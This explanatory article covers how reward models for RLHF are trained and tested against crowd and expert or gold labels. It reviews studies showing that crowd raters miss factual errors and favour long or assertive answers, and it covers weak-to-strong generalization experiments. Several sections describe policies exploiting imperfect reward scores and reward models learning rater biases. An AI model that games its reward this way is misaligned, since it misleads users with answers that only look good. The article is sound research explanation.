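# Reward model agreement with expert gold labels and with crowd raters

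## Reward models, crowd labels and gold labels

A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, is a computer model that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, so that the answers people preferred score higher, and then use the scores to train a language model of the kind that runs a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

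Most of the people who make these choices have no special training in the subject of the answers. A rater with no medical background may have to pick between two answers about drug doses. Some researchers therefore measure both how often a reward model agrees with ordinary raters and how often it agrees with a separate standard, such as a doctor's verdict or a program that checks the arithmetic. When the two rates differ, they give some evidence on whether training on human choices produces a model that identifies good answers or just answers people like.

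### From human choices to a score

Labelling starts with prompts, the questions and instructions that users type. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, and a person says which is best. In an early OpenAI study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) showed raters four texts at a time and asked them to choose one rather than score each, because people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers per prompt. Their reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves labour because a single ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

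The reward model itself begins as an ordinary language model. Developers take off the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

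where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 82% of the time. Training sets this prediction against what the rater did. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice: 0.20 if the rater chose A, 1.70 if the rater chose B. Over many thousands of pairs, the training algorithm shifts the scores to bring the total penalty down. Only the gap counts, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would yield the same 82%, and equal scores always yield 50%.

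The rater's choice is the only judgment of the answers used in this calculation. If the rater chose A but missed an error in it, training still raises A's score.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted far from its starting point, partly because a reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy. It draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's test of reward models, used an N of 16, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*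 (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used values up to 60,000. Both methods favor high-scoring answers whether or not they deserve their scores, so an error that would lower a reward model's test result by a fraction of a point can affect a large share of a policy's answers.

### Reward models and LLM judges

Many of the same tests also include LLM judges, which are general language models, such as GPT-4o or Claude, prompted to say which of several answers is better. *RightDiff* (2026) sorts graders into families and distinguishes LLM judges by their lack of training for the task. The model described above, which gives each answer one number, is a scalar reward model. A generative reward model is trained to grade, like a scalar reward model, but it outputs text, like an LLM judge. The text is usually a written assessment followed by a choice. In the simpler version in *GRAM* (2025), a language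 model reads both answers and predicts a label for the better one.

A scalar model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect the result, but order can strongly affect a judge that reads two answers side by side. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to choose between pairs of code snippets, then swapped the order and asked again. Qwen3-8B chose the same snippet both times in 0% of cases, because its choice followed the position. But judges can draw on the full abilities of a large general model. In the main results of Malik and colleagues, a scalar model from the Skywork series came first overall with 84.1, yet on mathematics it scored 77.6, against 89.8 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

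An LLM judge's agreement with doctors is evidence about a general language model. We can infer little from it about what a model learns from the choices of ordinary raters.

### How to read an accuracy figure

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the labelled winner higher. Random guessing scores 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves out pairs that the human voter called a tie, since they have no winner to predict. Most of the test by Malik and colleagues puts one correct answer among three wrong ones and counts a success only when the correct answer scores highest. Random guessing scores 25% there, so a score of 60% is much further above chance than it is on pairs.

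When the labels are people's preferences, raters disagree among themselves, so no reward model can agree with all of them and a good score can be well below 100%. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some of these contractors' labels predicted the same contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining contractors' choices with 69.6%, about as well as a second rater would have. When choosing among four options, the researchers on Ziegler's team agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired raters only 38% of the time on which text had the most positive tone and 46% on which summary was best.

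A reward model can score 100% on sums with known results. A score of 70% is therefore far below the highest attainable score on checked sums, but it is close to the highest attainable score on crowd preferences.

### What a crowd label records

A crowd label is a preference from raters or users who were not chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The InstructGPT researchers did screen their contractors, but for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and the ability to spot harmful text. Other crowd labels come from volunteers. Frick and colleagues used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, alongside answers that a program had checked.

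These labels also depend on the instructions given to raters. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same people could have given opposite labels to the same pair of responses at different stages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure and cultural context among other influences, and notes that a labeller may favor a confident answer even when it is wrong.

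### Where gold labels come from

A gold label is whatever a study takes as its standard of correctness or quality, so it may not be correct. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the "gold" standard is a 6-billion-parameter reward model that replaces human raters, and smaller reward models are trained to imitate it. This lets them study what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect copy of the standard, but the gold model's scores don't establish whether a response is true.

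Mechanical checks give the most reliable but narrowest labels. A program runs unit tests on a piece of code, compares a final number with the known result, or confirms that an answer follows an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. An answer labelled this way is called a checked answer. The check covers only the result, not how the model reached it. Frick and colleagues discarded most prompts on which fewer than a tenth of the answers were correct, partly because a language model can guess the right letter in a multiple-choice test and justify it with nonsense.

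An expert label is a judgement by someone trained in the answer's field. Experts can judge questions that no program can, such as whether a treatment suits a particular patient. The label records what the expert concluded with the time and sources available, and its value depends heavily on what the study asked the expert to judge.

Sometimes the researchers label the answers themselves. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. They put the word "expert" in quotation marks when describing these labels and concede that they are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". Researchers have good reason to label carefully, but they also know which result would support their hypothesis. Compared with these labels, paid crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and they missed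 more when the answer had an assertive tone.

The cheapest source of gold labels is agreement between language models. For the factual questions in *RewardBench 2*, two models judged each answer independently, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only where the verdicts matched, with spot checks by hand. If both models made the same error, the wrong label would count as gold unless a spot check caught it. For mathematics, the team used a majority vote to pick candidate problems and then checked every item by hand.

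### Expert preference is not correctness

Experts can label an answer as correct or as the better of two, and many studies treat these judgments as equivalent. Frick and colleagues explicitly make the general assumption that "expert humans would always prefer correct answers over incorrect ones". This is reasonable when one answer is right and the other is wrong. It doesn't help when both are right or both are partly wrong, and real conversations contain many such pairs.

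*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, blends the two. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics questions, and work experience in software engineering to judge code. They could search the internet to check facts, which brings their labels closer to verified correctness. But the programmers also had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. If a tidy program with a bug is compared with a messy one that works, either might win, and the final label doesn't show whether correctness or style decided it.

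When correctness isn't at issue, experts can disagree almost as much as if they had rated at random. Mokhova and colleagues built nearly 3,000 pairs of Python snippets in which both versions solve the problem and differ only in a quality such as the amount of commenting. Three of their 73 experts rated each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 on commenting, compared with 1.94 for ratings picked uniformly at random.

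Lin, Hirota and colleagues found a similar pattern with business proposals in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026). Without any examples to learn from, the language model they tested matched one expert's exact scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. They argue that such differences can reflect real diversity in professional judgement, and that a single stable standard may not exist. Departing from one expert's taste is not in itself a mistake for a reward model, but preferring a wrong dose to a right one is.

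### Approval predictor or correctness tracker

In an invented example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone tests positive and asks a chatbot how likely it is that they are ill. Answer A puts the probability at 95%, with three polished paragraphs explaining that a test with a 5% error rate is right 95% of the time, and ends with kind advice about seeing a doctor. Answer B correctly puts it at about 2%, with the explanation that among 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, while about 50 healthy people also test positive. Most raters don't work through the numbers and choose A, while a statistician chooses B.

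A conflict pair is one where the majority crowd label and the gold label differ on the winner. A reward model that matches the crowd label on such pairs is an approval predictor, while one that matches the gold label is a correctness tracker.

The training method suggests that a reward model will copy its raters' errors, since it penalises every departure from their choices. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that fitting the raters well does not show that their judgements "capture what we really care about". But a reward model may instead learn to prefer correct answers. Raters pick the right answer often enough that this preference would fit much of their data, and a reward model starts with whatever its underlying language model has already learned. Malik and colleagues found that on mathematics the choice of underlying model mattered far more than the choice of preference data. Reward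 models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is strong at mathematics, beat others ten times their size.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell whether a reward model tracks correctness or crowd approval. Suppose the crowd and gold labels disagree on 20 of 100 pairs. A model that predicted approval perfectly would score 100% against the crowd and 80% against the gold labels, which could easily be mistaken for a fair grasp of the subject. On the 20 conflict pairs alone, it would score zero against the gold labels. Real reward models fall somewhere between tracking only approval and tracking only correctness, and the same model may track correctness in school arithmetic and approval in medicine.

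Even a clear result on conflict pairs leaves its cause uncertain. A reward model could prefer the statistician's answer because it represents something about base rates, or only because it gives short answers higher scores.

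## Crowd raters and experts judging the same answers

A reward model that copied crowd raters perfectly would disagree with experts only where the raters do, so whether it tracks correctness or approval matters only in those cases. Few studies have measured this disagreement by giving both groups the same texts. They found wide disagreement on factual errors but little or none on some other judgements, such as which of two summaries better reflects a short post.

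### The researchers' early checks on their labellers

The first teams to train language models on human choices checked their labellers' choices against their own. The researchers had no special knowledge of the texts' subjects, but they had written the instructions and knew what they wanted. Early agreement was low. On summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labellers 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They suspected that some labellers took a shortcut by favouring summaries that repeated whole sentences from the article, which are quick to verify. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The labellers even preferred the trained model's summaries, which were mostly copied sentences, to summaries by human writers.

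Some of the same researchers then supervised their labellers much more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained each labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On pairs of summaries, where guessing gives 50%, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Allowing for sampling error, a trained labeller predicted a researcher's choice as well as another researcher did. But the task suited non-experts, because the summaries were of Reddit posts from forums that general readers could follow, and the labellers could read the whole post.

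Anthropic supervised crowdworkers more lightly in its early work on chatbots. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them by the quality of their labels. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. The task may explain the lower figure as much as the supervision does, because the conversations could be about anything and workers had no single source text to check answers against.

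### Factual errors that crowd raters missed

Agreement rates like these don't show what the labellers got wrong, but Hosking and colleagues looked at specific errors. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Using separate groups matters because looking for errors changes how people score. When the error-markers also gave overall scores, their scores followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's did.

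The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score:

score = baseline − w₁ × (error 1 present) − w₂ × (error 2 present) − …

Each weight w is the number of points that a text loses, on average, when it contains that error. The fitting method, Lasso, penalises large weights, so it sets a weight to zero when the error adds little to the prediction. Refusing to answer had the largest weight. Factual errors had a much smaller weight, and so did inconsistencies, where the answer misrepresents something in the user's request, such as the article to summarise. Four kinds of error had zero weight, but each occurred in under 1% of texts.

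The regression can't show whether raters noticed the factual errors and didn't mind them much, or didn't notice them. It also relies on crowdworkers to mark the errors, and unreliable marks make a weight look smaller than it is. The crowdworkers agreed less about facts than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The team's other experiment measured how many errors the crowd noticed. The researchers gave the language models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, simply or in complex language, and collected a fifth set of answers with no style instruction. They labelled 300 examples per type of error themselves and used those labels as the standard. In the answers with no style instruction, crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3%, about a fifth of the researchers' 20.3%. In assertive answers, crowdworkers reported them in 2.2%, less than a tenth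 of the researchers' 24.6%. In cautious answers, the crowd's rate was 7.1% and the researchers' was 12.5%.

If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five styles, each style had about 60. The difference between the researchers' 20.3% and 24.6% is then only two or three answers, too few to establish that assertive answers contain more errors. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is far too large to be explained by so few answers, although the counting method probably widened it. The team took the most common verdict among four crowd ratings per answer, so an error that only one rater spotted did not count. Developers who combine raters' choices by majority vote also lose what only a minority of raters noticed.

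Assertive answers, in which crowd raters found errors hardest to spot, also tended to get higher overall scores. The correlation between the assertiveness and overall ratings was 0.68. The researchers could not tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers seemed more assertive.

### Planted errors and length

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors themselves, so there is little doubt about which answer is correct. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, writing 12 versions of each answer that differed in accuracy, length and quality of English. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. An answer with blatant major errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and doing "Floga", a combination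 of flute-playing and yoga.

The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 "experts" and two language models. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, but the researchers did not match those degrees to the questions. The experts were therefore closer to well-educated readers than to specialists.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with 10^((R_B − R_A)/400) in place of exp(r_B − r_A). A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

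| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| About three major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 |

When both answers were long, the crowd tended to favour the correct one over the one with major errors. Their ratings imply that the correct answer would win 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts. But the crowd rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, while the experts did the opposite. Length also affected the experts, who gave a long answer with one minor error 1137 points, over 100 more than the short correct answer.

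The researchers then asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. If crowdworkers had noticed the errors but cared more about detail, they should have rated the flawed answers clearly lower on accuracy. Instead, they gave short answers with major errors 955 for accuracy and short correct answers 963, which is close to choosing at random. The experts gave them 787 and 1040.

The experts' ratings are rough, since they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons in the overall test. Both the experts and the crowd raters also declared many ties, which pulls all ratings towards the starting value of 1000. Neither limitation explains the crowd's preference for long, badly wrong answers over short, correct ones.

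### Graduates and crowdworkers in MultiPref

MultiPref, a public dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, allows a comparison on a much larger scale. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two people with a relevant graduate degree judged each pair, and 227 annotators took part, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). Most preference datasets don't allow this comparison because they either combine the raters' choices without recording who made them or have only one rater per conversation.

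*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups. Each had only two raters, so a split vote left no majority, and Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs of answers where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On another 14%, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner. Across the whole dataset, the rate of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling split votes.

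Expertise may not explain all these reversals. The two experts gave different verdicts on half of the pairs in the full dataset, and two experts who agree with each other would sometimes contradict two others who also agree. Jha doesn't estimate how often that would happen, so we can't tell how much of the 9.2% comes from the difference between experts and crowdworkers.

Factual mistakes by the crowd probably don't explain most of the reversals either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of MultiPref pairs on which annotators clearly disagreed and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. Differences in length and detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements, unclear prompts and formatting to 20% each, and errors in the answers to 14%. Zhang and colleagues did not separate experts from crowdworkers, so the shares could differ for disagreements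 between the two groups. But expertise is of little help on many of the prompts, such as one asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift.

The six language models ranked in the same order whether crowd raters or experts judged them, and their win rates shifted by no more than 2.8 points. In a ranking of ten models, Jha estimates an 86% probability that at least one would change place. A reward model is more sensitive to the choice of raters than either ranking, because it learns from the individual labels rather than their average. All three LLM judges Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, possibly because their developers had trained them on crowd preferences. Jha lacked the training records to check this.

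### Where crowd raters match experts

In some recent studies, crowd raters did about as well as experts. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited through Prolific labelled TikTok material for research on hate speech. An expert then relabelled 120 of the items without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual raters more than the raters agreed with one another, which suggests that the raters mostly made different errors and that a majority vote removed many of them.

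Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions*, found a similar match between learners and teachers of Swedish, whose rankings of phrases by difficulty correlated very highly. The researchers credit the method, since comparing two items may require less professional insight than judging one alone. But Wu and Aji's crowdworkers also compared answers, so comparison alone can't be enough to produce agreement with experts. The learners also had the advantage of knowing from experience which phrases were hard.

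For empathy, the result depends on whose judgement counts as correct. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had communication experts and crowdworkers rate 200 conversations between two people, in which one described a problem and the other offered support. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Across 21 questions, the median was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of the questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive, while one crowdworker said it validated the other person's emotions.

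Nine of the questions also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six, the crowd came closer to those people's ratings than the experts did, with median kappas of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. If the gold label is whether the person felt understood, the crowd were the better judges. Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may have rated generously out of politeness.

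*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) offers a way to decide when a difference between crowd raters and experts is an error. Raters can apply the developers' standards to more cases than the developers have time for, provide evidence about what is true or good, or have the authority to settle the matter by their preference. A crowdworker who likes a warm but clumsy reply has made a mistake in the first role, may be right in the second and can't be wrong in the third. A preference for an answer that recommends ten cups of coffee a day as a cure for stress is hard to defend in any of these roles, unless the developers want a record of people's tastes rather than good advice.

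### Lack of time, knowledge or tools

A rater can miss an error by reading too quickly, not knowing the subject, or having no way to check a claim. Paying for more time would help with the first problem, hiring specialists with the second, and providing search or a calculator with the third. Most of the studies don't separate these causes directly, but their details give some indication of which one was responsible.

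Lack of tools probably doesn't explain why crowdworkers missed errors in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, because the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the researchers paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and crowdworkers' median earnings were above £13 an hour, which implies that a typical crowdworker took less than three minutes to check two answers for several kinds of error. Lack of knowledge can't explain all of the missed errors either. Crowdworkers found inconsistencies with the request in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. Spotting one requires only comparing the answer with the request, which was on the same screen.

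When the researchers inserted an answer to a different prompt, these raters scored it lower than the answer it was paired with over 97% of the time, so they were not clicking at random. A standard attention check like this would not have identified the raters who missed factual errors.

Wu and Aji's experts took about two minutes per comparison and had no specialist knowledge of the questions, yet they separated accurate answers from inaccurate ones far better than the crowd did, so haste doesn't fully explain the results. The experts may have read more carefully or been more willing to look things up. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowdworkers classified texts using written rules. The study's other human coders agreed highly with each other on the clearer tasks and less on the harder ones, but on both, the crowdworkers agreed with those coders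 less than the coders agreed with each other. This also suggests that crowdworkers' effort matters, because if difficulty alone had held them back, they should have caught up on the clearer tasks.

Catching other errors does require subject knowledge. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare paragraph-length answers and explain their choices. Each question took them 15 to 30 minutes. One expert rejected an answer because it wrongly described blood thinners as breaking up clots. Another pointed out that two explanations of baldness both left out genetics.

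The researchers compared 50 of these expert explanations with 50 by crowd raters who had worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd raters 20 times. The experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and the crowd raters 6 times. The crowd raters more often based their choice on whether an answer was concise or specific. The two groups judged answers to different questions, and the crowd raters had less room to mention anything because their explanations were about a third as long. Their greater interest in conciseness and specificity is harder to explain by length. Both groups gave most weight to whether an answer was easy to follow.

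Xu and colleagues' data also include a direct comparison between experts and a crowd. For 65 questions, the experts chose between two answers by Reddit users, one with many upvotes and one with fewer. They preferred the more popular answer 62.4% of the time on average. The rate was 80% in history and 50% in physics, though each field had only about ten pairs or fewer. Upvotes measure preference loosely, but this agreement is modest for answers that were all written by people.

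WebGPT's raters could read the documents that the system had retrieved. Documents like these can help a rater check what an answer says, but they may not reveal what it leaves out. Someone who didn't know that genes influence baldness, for example, would have no reason to search for them. Catching such omissions takes a rater who knows the field, or a list of required points written by someone who does.

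Changing the questions is cheaper, but the results are mixed. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when giving a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. But raters can agree on a wrong answer, and Wu and Aji's crowd did no better when asked about accuracy alone. Brief training may not be enough either. The raters in one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets had an hour of training and were still less reliable than the experts, even on the simple question of whether a reply tried to explore the other person's feelings.

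Adding raters helps when their mistakes are independent. Stiennon and colleagues found that single labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time on part of their training data, and that the majority choice of three labellers agreed 77% of the time. If the labellers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, the majority would have agreed about 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The shortfall suggests that labellers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs. Discussion had a larger effect, raising agreement among the researchers to about 95%, though some may have simply deferred to a colleague. Unlike a vote, a discussion lets someone who noticed an error point it out when most raters have missed it.

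## How rater errors pass into a reward model

Training fits a reward model's scores to as many of the raters' choices as possible, so raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out, while mistakes that most raters share end up in the scores. Two worked examples show how much the results can differ even when the average rater is equally accurate in both.

### Random errors cancel out

Suppose each rater picks the correct answer with probability 0.7 on every pair, and nothing about the answers makes a mistake more likely. The training penalty is lowest when the model's predicted probability matches the raters' rate, so with enough data the model gives the correct answer a 70% chance of being preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. More careful raters would widen the gap, but the correct answer already scores higher on every pair.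 The model therefore agrees with the correct labels 100% of the time and with any one rater 70% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the raters it learned from.

A reward model can average out rater errors even with only one label per pair. A single label on a question about drug doses has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a model that memorised such labels would be wrong just as often. But if the model can detect a feature that correct answers share, it can pool the labels from thousands of pairs, and their errors will cancel.

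### Shared errors remain

Now suppose that raters are right 80% of the time on 80% of pairs, but only 30% of the time on the other 20%, where the wrong answer sounds better. They are still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), so overall accuracy alone would not distinguish this case from the previous one. But on the hard pairs, the penalty is lowest when the model gives the wrong answer a 70% chance of winning, and collecting more labels makes the model more likely to learn this mistake.

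With enough data, a pure approval predictor matches the majority of raters on every pair. It is right on the easy pairs and wrong on the hard ones, so it agrees with the gold labels, which are assumed correct here, on 80% of pairs. It agrees with a single rater's label on 78% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7).

| | Gold labels | Single crowd labels | Majority crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval predictor | 80% | 78% | 100% |
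| Correctness tracker | 100% | 70% | 80% |

The approval predictor matches the gold labels more often than it matches individual raters, even though it only predicts raters. It is also right more often than the raters are. Neither result proves that a reward model tracks correctness, because individual crowd labels include random mistakes that no model can predict. These mistakes lower the predictor's agreement with the raters but not with the gold labels.

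### Working out which side a model takes

When a study reports only overall accuracy, readers can often work out how the model did on conflict pairs from three numbers. Let a be the share of pairs on which the majority crowd label and the gold label agree, c the model's accuracy against the majority crowd labels, and g its accuracy against the gold labels. Let x be the share of the agreeing pairs on which the model picks the common winner, and y the share of conflict pairs on which it sides with the crowd. Then

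c = a·x + (1 − a)·y

g = a·x + (1 − a)·(1 − y)

The term a·x appears in both lines because, on agreeing pairs, a model that matches one label matches the other. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it and leaves c − g = (1 − a)(2y − 1), so

y = 1/2 + (c − g) / (2(1 − a))

Suppose the crowd and gold labels agree on 80% of pairs, and a model scores 70% against the crowd labels and 66% against the gold labels. Then y is 0.5 + 0.04/0.40, or 0.60, so the model matches the crowd label on three out of five conflict pairs even though its two scores differ by only four points. For the approval predictor in the table, c is 1 and g is 0.8, so y is 1.

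The formula holds only if the same pairs have both labels. If c comes from one test and g from another, the a·x terms may not cancel. With a at 0.8, a five-point difference between the tests in the model's accuracy on agreeing pairs would shift the estimate of y by ten points, enough to make a balanced model look like an approval predictor. Ties must also be excluded from both scores.

Each pair also needs many raters. With three per pair in the example above, the majority would conflict with the gold label on 24% of pairs. About a third of those conflicts would arise because at least two raters slipped on an easy pair. The approval predictor gets these pairs right, so its y would fall from 1 to 0.65. With one rater per pair, y would be 0.47, which would look like a slight preference for correctness. Even with reliable labels, if a is 0.8, a test of 1,000 pairs has only 200 conflict pairs,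 so the estimate of y has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points.

### Random and predictable errors in experiments

Researchers seldom know which of their raters' errors are random. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got round this by using a small language model in place of the raters. The team, at OpenAI, trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model, the student, on its labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

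PGR = (student − small model) / (larger model with correct labels − small model)

If the small model scores 60%, the larger model trained on correct labels scores 70% and the student scores 65%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied all of the small model's errors would have a PGR of zero.

In one experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues trained student models on labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. A student trained on labels from a simple classifier, whose calculations it could reproduce exactly, ended up little more accurate than its labels, but one trained on correct labels with some flipped at random became substantially more accurate than its labels. The researchers then added random flips to a reproducible classifier's labels. The student's accuracy came close to that of the classifier without the flips, so it had averaged out the random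 errors and copied the predictable ones.

The team also made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence to each question in a set of language benchmarks, stating the small model's answer. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. In another test, they flipped the labels on the longest examples, and students learned this error much faster than a small model's ordinary mistakes.

These were classification tasks and involved no reward model. But a rule based on length is very easy to learn, and the crowd raters in Wu and Aji's study rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. A reward model trained on such judgments could reproduce the mistake without learning anything about the subject.

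### Burns and colleagues on reward modelling

Burns and colleagues also ran the main version of their experiment on reward models, using comparisons from the training data for ChatGPT's own reward models. They trained a small model on half of the comparisons, then trained a large model on the small model's labels for the other half. Because the gold labels were the original human choices, the experiment measures whether a large model can avoid learning a small model's mistakes about what people prefer. It can't show whether a reward model avoids learning people's factual mistakes.

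The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. But on the language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half. The team list why the results differ as an open question.

The student's copying of the small model's errors explains at least part of the poor result. A student that was always right would agree with the small model as often as the small model was right. Students often agreed with it noticeably more than that, so they had learned some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the small model, its accuracy against the human choices rose early in training and then fell, although it saw each example only once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about five percentage points, but finding the peak requires gold labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025)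 also recommends, on theoretical grounds, that developers avoid training the student for too long.

Other results are more encouraging. Larger students reproduced fewer of the small model's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to reproduce them. Extra training on predicting the text of the answers, without labels showing which answer people had preferred, raised the student's PGR by 10 to 20 points. Combining this with the ideal stopping point brought the PGR to 30 to 40%. The student apparently contained useful information about answer quality that training on the labels alone did not bring out.

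One method rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language benchmarks, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest labelling model and the largest student. But OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

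Burns and colleagues also warn that their design may make copying errors look less likely than it is. Their large models had no particular practice at imitating small models, but language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may predict human errors much more easily.

### Later tests with weak labels

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the reward-modelling experiment with open models and six public preference datasets, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. Its gold labels were the datasets' own labels, some of which come from AI. On all six datasets, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student beat the 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had labelled its training data, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points. With Qwen models of similar sizes, the student did better on three datasets and worse on three.

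For the Llama students, the PGR ranged from 32% to 146%, far above the 10% that Burns and colleagues found. But only about two to five points separated the small model from a large model trained on gold labels, so a one-point improvement could change the PGR by 20 to 50 percentage points. The results still show that a student can average out some of a weak labeller's errors about preferences, at least when the two models are fairly close in ability.

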